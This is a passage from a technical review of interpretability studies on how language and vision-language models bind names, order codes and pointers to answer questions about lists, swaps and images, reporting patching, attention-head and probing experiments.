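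They then copied the running summaries $S$ in that block just before the final token, and the answer changed equally often. Copying the residual stream that entered the block at the final token changed nothing, so the information about which key to look up was in these summaries.

Patching only the residual stream leaves those summaries in place, so linear layers above the patch can bring back information about the original question. Zeng and colleagues found signs of this in the larger Qwen3.5 models, where later linear layers carried a weaker signal of the queried key that could still guide retrieval after the main block was removed. The patched runs in Granite and RecurrentGemma may therefore contain information about both the original question and the patched-in one, although one would expect this to restore the original answer at least as often as it produced an unrelated one.

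The dictionary experiments also cannot show which lookup the models use, because both runs contain the same dictionary in the same order, so positional, lexical and reflexive lookups would all return the same entry. Running the TargetRebind prompts while copying the summaries along with the residual stream would distinguish the three. Sorting the unexplained answers by their distance from the positional index would then show whether Granite and RecurrentGemma use a different kind of lookup or only a very imprecise positional one.

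## Evidence from attention heads and the geometry of activations

Whole-vector patching cannot show whether the model keeps order, names and pointers in separate parts of the vector. Studying individual attention heads gives more detail, because an experimenter can split a head's match score for a listed token into the contribution of each feature that produced it.

### Splitting an attention score

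Lee and colleagues do this by comparing matches with mismatches. A head's match score is the dot product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, up to a constant. To find the part that depends on order, they pair each query with a key $k_+$ from the place that the query is looking for and a key $k_-$ from some other place. They then average the products of every query coordinate with every key coordinate and subtract:

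$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_+^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_-^{\top}]$$

If the two keys are alike in everything except order, the contributions of all other features cancel.

In a small example, the vectors have two coordinates. The first is $+1$ for the first group and $-1$ for the second, and the other is $+1$ for Ann and $-1$ for Joe. Both keys carry the same randomly chosen name. The product of the order coordinates is always $1$ for $k_+$ and $-1$ for $k_-$, while all the other products average to zero:

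$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the order coordinate is left. In a real head, a feature is usually spread over many coordinates, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ are directions in query space, the columns of $V$ are the matching directions in key space, and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. The feature's *rank* is the number of directions needed to capture 99 per cent of the squared strengths, and these directions span its *subspace*.

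In a test on small attention heads trained on features of known rank, the method found the right ranks when a head had enough coordinates to keep the features apart, but not when the features had to overlap.

### Order and names in the same heads

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They wrote 3,000 prompts with nine pairs of objects and boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" They kept the nine heads that picked the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The queries came from the final token and the keys from the box labels.

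To isolate the name, they copied each prompt and replaced "jam" with "pen" in both the list and the question. The label "Z" is then in the same position in both lists but paired with a different name, so the matching key differs from the other key only in the name.

The contrast for order is less clean because it compares the correct box with the other boxes, and the correct box matches the question by name as well as by place. The team reduced this problem by asking about the same object in every prompt while shuffling the list, so the object's name could add only about one direction to the contrast. They also tested the resulting subspace on objects they had not used to find it.

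The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical subspace rank 9 or 10. Nine equidistant position codes would need eight dimensions, so in two or three dimensions some positions must be closer together than others. This would help explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models confuse neighbouring groups. Names have no natural sequence and apparently occupy more dimensions.

To test whether the heads use these subspaces, Lee and colleagues changed the keys of the correct box and a randomly chosen wrong box in 1,000 new prompts:

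$$\tilde{k}_{\text{correct}} = k_{\text{correct}} + P\,(k_{\text{wrong}} - k_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the chosen subspace, and the wrong box receives the opposite change. The two boxes exchange their order codes, their names or both, and keep everything else. Exchanging only the order codes or only the names moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect. The team repeated the experiment in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

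These results show that order and name can influence the same head through different directions. They also make it less likely that a model has one set of heads for order and another for names. The effects are averages, so a head could still rely mainly on order in some prompts and on the name in others. The team measured where the heads attended but did not measure whether the model's answer changed.

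The same subspaces can be used to divide up a single score. Lee and colleagues write the query as

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

and multiply each part by the key. If the three products for the correct box are 2, 3 and 1, the total is 6 points, of which order supplied a third. In their published example, the name contributed more than order, though they caution that this may be because its subspace has more dimensions. The order part also gave points to one wrong box and the lexical part to another. Any overlap between the subspaces counts as order, because they remove that part first.

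Some of the score in the example belongs to neither part. The remainder might include a pointer, since Lee and colleagues describe the reflexive lookup but never isolate it. It could equally come from the distance between tokens or another feature the head responds to. The pointer should be weak in this task anyway, because the boxes come last in their groups.

### Facts addressed by order of mention

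Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, makes a much stronger claim for order. Zhou argues that a model represents the fact a question asks about by its place among the stated facts, "not by the name the question contains". The hypothesis is that at an intermediate layer the final token's vector has the form

$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_{p} + \varepsilon$$

for a question $q$ about fact number $p$ in a context $C$. The term $c_C$ is common to all questions about that context. The *address* $a_p$ is the same for the $p$-th fact of every context, whatever it is about, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Later layers use the address to read the answer from the context.

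If this is right, switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second always changes the vector by $a_2 - a_1$. Zhou estimates this change by averaging it over many lists and calls the result an *ordinal vector*, then tests the idea by adding this vector to the final token of a new list. Suppose the list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is what Petra eats. Adding the ordinal vector from first to second should make the model answer "amaranth".

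The main test used lists of four facts, all twelve moves from one fact to another, and 12,288 trials per model. The edits were within a layer or two of the retrieval layers found by patching. These are the percentages of trials in which the model gave the intended answer:

| Change to the final token | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3 4B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector added | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
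| Random vector of the same length added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Replaced by the vector for the other question about the same list | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

Each ordinal vector comes from lists with other names and foods, so the top row is good evidence that the models use the same code for order across lists. The effect held in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A vector computed from simple lists also worked on short paragraphs, though less often (44.5, 42.4 and 14.0 per cent).

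Zhou also tested whether the code represents the order of names or the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the vectors for questions about names like Carol were closer to the address for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in at least 96 per cent of cases. Ordinal vectors chosen by the order of the facts changed Qwen's answer as intended in 65.3 per cent of trials, while those chosen by the order of the names never did. The code therefore doesn't represent the order of names. It might still represent the order of foods instead of facts, because the pear is also the second food.

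In a separate experiment, the ordinal vector worked less well with more facts. Its success rate in Qwen fell from 75.6 per cent with four facts to 50.4 with six and 33.7 with eight. The rate also fell in the other two models, to 21.1 per cent in Gemma and 7.2 in Llama with eight facts. Later addresses are closer together. In a list of eight, the distance between the last two was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. Across models and list lengths, an ordinal vector reached a fact more reliably the farther that fact's address was from its nearest neighbour.

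When Zhou removed the later facts from a list, the earlier addresses hardly moved, so their spacing depends on how many facts came before and not on how many follow. In the formula fitted by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, by contrast, the blur depends on how far through the list a group is. If Zhou's result also holds in lists of twenty, most of the last groups' advantage must come from something other than widely spaced addresses.

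The code appears early in training. Zhou examined ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens, the change between two questions depended on the people they named, not the order of the facts, but the model could hardly answer any questions yet. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the order of the facts reversed the change.

### Whether the experiments could detect a name or a pointer

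The claim that models use order rather than names needs support from an experiment that could have detected a lookup by name. Most of Zhou's experiments could not detect one directly.

The ordinal vector has the same limitation as the averages in Li and Webb's two-pair test. Its success proves that there is a code for order, but averaging removes anything specific to one name. (*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* averages its binding-ID directions over 100 prompts with random words to get exactly this effect.)

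Zhou also replaced the final token's whole vector with one from a question about a different list. The model then answered with the fact from its own list at the position the other question had asked about in 80.9 per cent of trials in Qwen, 72.0 in Gemma and 51.3 in Llama. But the two lists had no names or foods in common, so a name or pointer from the other list had nothing to match, as in the missing-word tests on gemma-2-2b-it.

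Comparing the two edits hints at a second signal. On the same prompts, adding the ordinal vector succeeded in 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 per cent of trials in the three models, about 25 to 28 points less often than replacing the whole vector. Adding a vector leaves in place any trace of Petra's name that replacement would remove, and this trace would keep favouring her food. The gap could also arise because the ordinal vector is an average, and so a less exact address than the one in a real vector. If a name signal persists, failed edits should return the original answer more often than an answer from a neighbouring fact, so counting each kind of failure would help distinguish the two explanations.

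Zhou also looked for names in the geometry by testing how much of the variation between questions an average vector for each person could explain. Averages taken across different lists explained none of it. This is unsurprising, because the third person in one list shares only a position with the third person in another.

A more informative version of the test kept the same four names and foods and only rearranged them. After the first layer, the named person explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variation. At the layers where Zhou made the edits, order explained 64 per cent in Qwen, 22 per cent in Gemma and 44 per cent in Llama. Adding the person raised these figures by 7, 2 and 10 percentage points respectively. The test could have detected a strong name code at these layers, but it detected a weak one. However, variance is a poor guide to influence, because a later head can respond strongly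 to a small part of a vector. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, which both studies used, Lee and colleagues found heads whose attention depends on the name.

The result for Gemma is harder to explain by an address alone. At the layer Zhou edited, the food the question asked for explained 43 per cent of the variation, about twice as much as order. Zhou treats this as a sign that the answer is beginning to appear, but a pointer to the food would produce the same result. When Zhou copied such a vector into a list without that food, Gemma rarely gave the food as its answer, which is also consistent with a pointer. A partly formed answer remains possible. Only a test in which both lists contain the food, at different positions, would distinguish order from a pointer or a partly formed answer.

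With three facts such as "Alice loves Bob" and "Carol loves David", Zhou asked both whom Alice loves and who loves Bob. An address for each combination of fact and role explained 65 to 82 per cent of the variation. In some of these questions the target comes first, which is where pointers should matter most, but the edits again used vectors averaged over other names, so this test doesn't settle the matter either.

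The findings are therefore compatible with the three-lookup account. They cover the narrower case of lists of up to eight facts, where positional lookup should be strong, and mostly use methods that isolate order. When Enouen and Galhotra patched the same three models on lists of twenty groups with matching words, the lexical and reflexive lookups together determined between 28 and 47 per cent of answers. Zhou accepts that models also use these two lookups on long lists. The experiments don't support the broader claim that the name plays no part even in short lists. Running the TargetRebind prompts with four facts would test that claim directly.

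### Positional and symbolic heads

In a different line of research, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) classifies whole heads by how their attention scores would change if the vectors they attend to were shuffled while the query stayed the same. A head is *positional* if each position keeps its score whichever vector is there, and *symbolic* if each vector keeps its score wherever it moves.

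A head can be purely both only if it gives every token the same score. If the score doesn't depend on the vector and doesn't depend on the place, nothing is left for it to depend on. Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this for heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic:

$$\text{Var}(\lambda) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

The left side is the variance of the head's scores $\lambda$. $D_{\text{pos}}$ is the average squared change in the score at a place when the vectors are shuffled, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is the average squared change in a vector's score when the vector moves. When both are small, the scores must be nearly equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly.

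The theorem is compatible with the finding that one head can use both order and names, because it excludes only heads that are both purely positional and purely symbolic. A head whose score depends partly on the place and partly on the vector is neither. Some tasks require such a head. If a name occurs twice and the model has to return the value given with its last occurrence, it needs the name to find the two candidates and the place to choose between them. Urrutia and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-head model, a purely positional or purely symbolic head cannot do this, but a head with two rotation speeds, one of them zero, can.

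The attention heads of gemma-2-2b-it were tested on lists of 256 names and favourite colours by exchanging two pairs and comparing the attention before and after. A positional score measures how similar the attention at the two places stays, and a symbolic score measures how closely it follows the exchanged pairs. For example, if two pairs receive attention in the ratio 3:1 before the exchange, the ratio afterwards would be 3:1 if only place mattered and 1:3 if only the words mattered. If both contribute equally, the ratio is 1:1, which is equally similar to 3:1 and 1:3, so the head gets 0.89 out of 1 on both scores. A head can therefore score high on both even if it didn't spread its attention evenly on the original list.

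Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and those in later layers were more symbolic. One head in layer 12 scored fairly high on both measures. Separating its scores by rotation speed showed that most of the strength was in the slowest rotations, which were symbolic, and some was in an intermediate range, which was positional.

### Token position and place in a list

The later heads of gemma-2-2b-it are symbolic, but they could still use the positional lookup rather than the lexical one, because "positional" has a different meaning for heads than for lookups. A positional head, as Urrutia and colleagues use the term, attends to a location in the text, such as five tokens back, whatever is there. The positional lookup searches for a code, such as "third group", that earlier layers have written into the vectors of the listed entities. If the vectors are shuffled, that code moves with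 them, so a head that performs a positional lookup purely by matching such codes counts as symbolic.

Heads in layers without positional encoding are, by definition, symbolic on every input, but they can still match one order code with another.

Exchanging whole pairs in the prompt leads to the same classification. If Alice and her colour move from third place to seventh, the model gives them the code for seventh place, and a question about Alice then retrieves that code. The head's attention follows Alice to her new place, as it would in a lexical lookup of her name. The scores of gemma-2-2b-it's heads therefore distinguish attention to fixed locations from everything else, but not positional from lexical lookup.

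Zhou tested location against order directly by adding filler to some facts, which moves the later ones without changing their order. The ordinal vector led to the fact at the intended place in the list more often than to the fact at the corresponding distance from the question, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. This agrees with the earlier evidence that filler barely affects the order code.

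The distinction also limits what can be learned from the 2026 follow-up to the work on head types. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* trained small transformers, with one head in each of twelve layers, on two kinds of puzzle. In one, a number specifies how many tokens to move back. In the other, a letter identifies the earlier pair to go to. Accuracy reached its maximum only when the heads had become purely positional or purely symbolic. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, while the number puzzle needed both kinds. (The paper also describes a "Reflexive" function, but this merely preserves a token's current information through later layers and has nothing to do with the reflexive lookup.)

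The small transformers trained on 17-token sequences. On the letter puzzle, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent up to about 850 tokens, whereas on the number puzzle it collapsed soon after the training length. The study offers a geometric reason. A head that finds locations with a single rotation has to fit all of them around one circle. With $n$ tokens, the gap between the best score and the next best is at most

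$$\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

when scores range from $-1$ to $1$. The limit is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A search by letter doesn't have this limit if its rotation is slow enough or absent. GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all without step-by-step reasoning, showed a similar contrast on one-step versions of the puzzles. With 100 tokens, each was right less than 10 per cent of the time when counting back and more than 65 per cent when following a letter.

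These results don't measure how well a model can find the tenth group in a list, because the positional lookup doesn't count tokens. But a code for list order faces a related constraint if it has only the two or three dimensions that Lee and colleagues found. Unless the code's vectors can grow longer, each additional group has to fit into the same small space, so neighbouring groups end up closer together.

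## Tests beyond fixed lists of distinct pairs

Filler text and varied wording barely changed the pattern of lookups until the text became very long. But in those tests, nothing changed after the list ended, no entity belonged to two groups, and every question identified a group by naming its members. Several studies from 2026 drop one of these conditions, and others replace the list with an image.

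### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Suppose a model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. It is then told to swap the items in R and S, and asked what Box R contains. The answer is now "sock", but the name "R" and the order code of its clause both lead to "rabbit", so the model has to account for the swap somewhere in its computation.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg compare two ways of handling a swap. In a *global state update*, the model works out the new contents of every box as it reads the swap, then looks up the answer when the question arrives. In *retrieval-conditioned rebinding*, the model keeps the original bindings and applies the swap only when the question arrives. If the question is about one of the two swapped boxes, the model replaces that box's binding ID with the other's; otherwise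 it keeps the ID. It then retrieves the object with the resulting ID. Box R has ID 0, which the swap changes to 1, so the model retrieves the sock, which has ID 1 in the original list.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the swap sentence cannot change the vectors at "rabbit" and "sock", which come before it. Even a global update would have to write a second set of bindings somewhere later. Oh and Demberg looked for such a record in Gemma-2 9B by patching the full stop after the swap sentence. If the full stop held a complete record, the patch should have carried over the new contents of all three boxes, but it affected the answer for only one. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect for every box. This is weak evidence, because the answer has to reach the colon whether or not the model makes a global update. The result at the full stop is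 more informative, though a record spread over several tokens of the swap sentence could survive a patch to one of them.

Tang and colleagues found similar evidence with probes. They gave CodeLlama-13B a description of seven boxes, then sentences that added, removed or moved objects. Probes on the vector at the final token could tell whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30 per cent, against about 12 per cent for guessing. The final token's vector therefore holds the contents of the box in question but little about the others.

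Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads that carry out the rebinding in Gemma-2 9B, and kept 38 of 672. With only these heads intact, the model ranked the correct object first in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. The correct object's average lead over the others was 2.8 points, down from 8.9 in the full model.

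Seventeen heads in this circuit determine where it reads from. To show this, Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention patterns at the colon from a run in which the correct object was in the first clause. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79 points. In a control, they copied the patterns from a prompt with the same arrangement but new objects, which raised the score of the new object "egg" by only 0.26. A small effect was almost certain here, since an attention pattern consists of weights on positions and contains no words. The 6.79-point rise shows that redirecting these heads' attention is enough to raise another object's score. It doesn't show whether the heads found the position by order, by name or by a reflexive pointer, although Oh and Demberg call the test a "pointer intervention".

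A further experiment isolates order. Oh and Demberg averaged the heads' attention queries and keys over 100 prompts with random words, which leaves a direction for each binding ID, and shifted the vectors from one ID towards another. If the heads match IDs, shifting either the query or the keys should redirect attention, and shifting both should cancel out. These are the changes in the logarithm of the attention ratio between the new clause and the original one:

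| Model | Heads kept | Circuit accuracy (full model) | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 38 of 672 | 0.89 (1.00) | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 83 of 768 | 0.91 (1.00) | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 (0.71) | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.84 (0.99) | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma-2 9B, the query shift typically multiplied the ratio by about 14, and the combined shift had almost no effect. In the Llama models only the keys seemed to matter, and Oh and Demberg conclude that these models rely more on binding information in the keys. But a key has an effect only if some query matches it. The Llama queries may hold the same information in a form that an average direction misses, as Oh and Demberg acknowledge in their limitations. The answers don't show the same contrast between model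 families. The combined shift changed Llama-3.1 8B's answer scores about as much as a random shift did (1.05 against 1.02 points), but it changed Gemma-2 9B's scores about three times as much as a random shift did (1.57 against 0.48).

The small effects in Gemma-3 12B are less surprising because the averaged directions encode only order information, and this model had one of the lowest positional ratios in Enouen and Galhotra's comparison.

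The positional lookup therefore appears to survive a swap, at least in Gemma-2 9B. It is unknown whether the lexical lookup also does. The swap sentence mentions "S", so a model could carry that name to the final token and find the sock by searching for "S". The object comes last in its clause, where lookup by name is usually strong. Oh and Demberg repeated the tracing with five boxes and an extra swap, but not with prompts where order and name lead to different answers. Adding a swap to both lists in a TargetRebind pair would create such prompts.

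Successive swaps would be harder. If Boxes R and S exchange items and then S and T do, the rabbit moves from Box R to Box T. To find it at question time, the model has to go from T back to S before it can go from S back to R.

### Removing an object that occurs twice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only distinct entities, and Tang and colleagues found a fault that this condition hides. When CodeLlama-13B processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the word "jar" in that sentence, and the mark makes "jar" a less likely answer for every box. With only one jar, this works as well as removing it from Box 2.

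Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail in three situations, and wrote 300 prompts for each. These are the percentages of prompts in which the model wrongly left out the object:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The removal names a box that never held the object | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56 | 27 |
| The object returns after its removal | 62 | 1 |

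Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the object in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less often when the object had returned (24 and 50 per cent), presumably because the model also has to identify which instruction came last.

These failures show that a code attached to a word, rather than to a word in a particular box, can determine the answer. They don't show how repetition affects the three lookups, because the mark is a separate signal that can override a correct lookup. But a lexical or reflexive lookup that identified only the word "pill" would have a similar problem with two pills. Tang and colleagues also found a more precise mark at the box label, which recorded the removal of a particular object from a particular box, but erasing it didn't change whether the model left the object out.

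### Two characters at one token

A model can also hold information about two entities at one token and use only part of it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, with four sentences about each that implied a trait such as patience. At the end of every sentence, a probe had to predict the traits of all the characters so far. For character $e$, it computes

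$$\mathbf{p}_e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^{\top}\mathbf{h}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector at the full stop, each $W_k$ is a linear classifier called a *slot*, and $\alpha_{e,k}$ is the weight that a learned router gives to slot $k$.

Training alone determined what each slot did. One came to predict the trait of the character being described, and another the trait of the previous character. Average accuracy over all characters and positions was 29.7 per cent with one slot, 47.0 with two and 56.3 with four. The weights of the two main slots were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so in the sentences about Bob, the model encodes Alice's trait differently from Bob's.

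To find out which code the model uses, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote lists of six characters with one trait each. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order, and the model has to complete "The tall character is named". In the counterfactual list, Alice and Carol swap traits. Patching the vectors at Alice's and Carol's sentences moved the answer towards Carol. Patching those at Bob's and David's sentences, where the previous-entity code holds the swapped traits, had no effect. The result was the same when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall. But the model did use the previous-entity code to answer "Who came after Alice?" and to judge whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

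Patching whole sentences moves every code they contain, so this experiment doesn't separate the three lookups. It supports an assumption all three share, that the information for answering a question about a group is on the group's own tokens. If the tokens of group 11 hold a copy of group 10, a model might confuse the two groups by reading that copy. The experiment makes this explanation of near misses less likely, because the model apparently doesn't read the copy when answering factual questions.

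While Bogdan and Lindsey patched Bob's sentence, Alice's own sentence still said that Alice was tall. The model might fall back on the copy if the original were missing, and the null result does not rule this out.

In some sentences, no single name or verb is enough to identify the answer. Bogdan and Lindsey tested "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and asked for the word that completes "Alice is the one who prepares". Both bindings of "food" become complete only at the word "food". The two sentences contain the same names and verbs, so a model has to keep "Alice" and "prepares" together as a unit. Questions about the three-entity lists of Gur-Arieh and colleagues also name two members of a group, but either one is enough to identify the group. Here, a lexical lookup using "Alice" matches both sentences, and the positional lookup has the same problem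 because it needs the name to find the position.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Much larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also often made errors. Most models were almost perfect when each statement had its own sentence, and they did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the names come last and each can hold its own pairing with "food". The difficulty therefore comes from the shared token rather than the number of facts.

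Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the difficult sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that such models might form one vector for each name and verb, keep the pairs in separate slots, or put one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop. They measured only these models' answers, so they can't tell which. The models also had to answer immediately, without the chance to reason in writing and first restate the sentence as two simple ones.

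### Questions by number

Models are often bad at questions such as "Which item is third from the end?", which is surprising if they store an order code. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last letter in "X, V, Z, Y", without step-by-step reasoning, and it was wrong 27 per cent of the time. It was wrong in most trials when asked for the second-to-last branch of a Python snippet with two branches, although that prompt is confusing because it calls the whole snippet a "branch".

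The larger experiments used lists of 5, 10 and 20 items, with three worked examples before each question. On lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5 9B found the item at a given position counting from the start in 83.9 per cent of trials, but counting from the end in only 16.1 per cent. Counting from the end was also harder for the frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models could count the items in a list, and Qwen3.5 9B gave the correct length every time.

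An order code is not enough for these questions because of what the model has to do with it. In a list of $n$ items, the item in place $m$ from the end is in place

$$n - m + 1$$

from the start. An item's code cannot contain its distance from the end, because the model writes the code before it has read the rest of the list. For the third item from the end of twenty, the model has to find the length, calculate 18, produce the code for place 18 and then search for it. A question about a bound entity needs none of this arithmetic. The model copies the code it finds at "Tim" and looks for the same code elsewhere, just as a cloakroom attendant can match a ticket to a coat without knowing how many coats hang after it.

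Zhou's test of removing later facts indicates that the code at the final token, too, marks position from the start of the list. The model computes this code after reading the whole list, so it could in principle have depended on the list's length.

Zhang and colleagues also propose that a model must subtract one place from another, and that rotary positional encoding makes this difficult. They argue that the encoding affects only attention queries and keys, so positions never enter the residual stream. That is true of a token's location in the text, but the patching experiments show that the order code for list items is in the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues also use such a code to explain why counting works. The need for subtraction is a good reason for the asymmetry, whichever encoding the model has.

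The network's design doesn't make the task impossible either. Zhang and colleagues trained small add-on weight matrices for Qwen3.5 4B on questions about position, then tested the model on Python list expressions it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 17 to 71 per cent on indexing from the end, and from 93 to 99 per cent on indexing from the start. Written reasoning also helped larger models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy rose from 63 to 94 per cent when it could write up to 256 tokens before answering.

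The failures are therefore not evidence against the positional lookup. The successes don't support it either, because Zhang and colleagues measured only answers, and a model might use one code to answer "What is the third item?" and another for binding. Adding one of Zhou's ordinal vectors while the model answers such a question would test whether the codes are the same.

### Objects in images

A *vision-language model* combines a language model with a vision encoder, which divides an image into patches and turns each into a vector. The language model takes these vectors as input tokens, placed before the text. Objects in an image have no order of mention, but the model still has to bind each colour to the right object.

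Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they replaced the final token's vector with the one from a run on an image with different colours and a different question. Replacing it at layers up to 19 didn't change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the original image's colour at the place the other question asked about, and from layer 23 it gave the other image's colour. The same sequence occurs in text. Because the other image's colours did not appear in the original, the experiment could detect only a code for place, like the one with new drinks in the belief stories.

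In an earlier experiment, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025, *Visual symbolic mechanisms*) did test place against shape. They showed the same model four objects in a square grid and asked for the colour of the object with a given shape. They then shifted the attention keys of the image patches so that two objects exchanged place codes but kept their shapes and colours. A direct search for the shape would still have found the right colour. Shifting the keys in layers 21 to 28 instead made the model give the other object's colour, with 93 to 99 per cent effectiveness. Place clearly outweighed shape, but a grid of four has only corners, so the experiment cannot show whether the place code becomes unreliable in the middle of a larger arrangement.

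To trace where the code comes from, Cui and colleagues also trained linear probes on the patches containing the squares. The probes predicted each square's place almost perfectly, and they gave the same place for the background above and below it. To test whether the background matters, the team swapped the place codes of the left and right squares while keeping the colours the same. Swapping the codes only in the patches that contained the squares didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping them across whole vertical strips did. In text, by contrast, the order codes are usually on one token or a few neighbouring ones.

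The language model can also build its own code. Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about place by replacing each square's patches with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre, and the background with that of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Exchanging only the squares' patches now changed the answer, in layers between 11 and 20. This code is more like the one in text, because it is local to the objects and forms inside the language model, but it serves mainly as a backup.

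The visual code resembles the positional lookup in that it doesn't depend on what the object is, and later layers exchange it for the answer. Several differences make it risky to treat them as the same mechanism:

- The code for a list records order and hardly responds to distance. With three equally spaced squares, being first from the left and being in the left part of the image are the same thing. Further tests by Cui and colleagues indicate that the encoder represents both absolute and relative position, while the language model's backup is mainly relative.
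- Vision encoders generally let every patch attend to every other. The direction of attention, which explains why text models need pointers for some questions, therefore doesn't restrict the encoder, and there is no reason to expect the same effect of target slot.
- A question about the square to the left of the green one requires the model to find green and then move one place. The positional lookup returns another member of the same group and never moves to a neighbour.

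The place code can also appear in the vectors at the question's words. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed an object in each cell of a four-by-four grid and took the vector at the object's name, such as "dog", for each image. They subtracted the object's average vector, then averaged the results over many objects to get one vector for each cell. Adding these vectors at the object's name reversed the model's preference between "left" and "right" in about 64 per cent of cases, the median over 11 models. Random vectors of the same length did so in about 30 per cent. The cell vectors encode coordinates, and the experiment didn't test whether they also encode rank.

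Strengthening the encoder's code improves answers on photographs. Cui and colleagues added the directions from their probes to every image token and asked about the relation between two objects. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent in Gemma-3 4B and from 60 to 82 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B. The change corrected 40 per cent of Gemma's earlier errors and 54 per cent of Qwen's, while random directions corrected 10 and 13 per cent. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which inflates the results for both methods, but the gains persisted when they used a fixed strength chosen on other images. No one has tried the equivalent in text, where strengthening the order code should help least in the middle of a long list because the code is blurred there.

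*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) defines a task in which identical objects swap places in a video and the model has to say where one of them ends up. No words describe the swaps. The model cannot identify the target by its appearance, and the target's original position is wrong once it has moved, so the model has to update the position from frame to frame. In Oh and Demberg's prompts, by contrast, a single sentence names both boxes.

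Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask About the Right Moment* that open models from eight families performed close to chance on such games. In their remedy, the model identifies which cup hides the object at a moment when the evidence is visible, and a separate tracking program follows that cup to the end.
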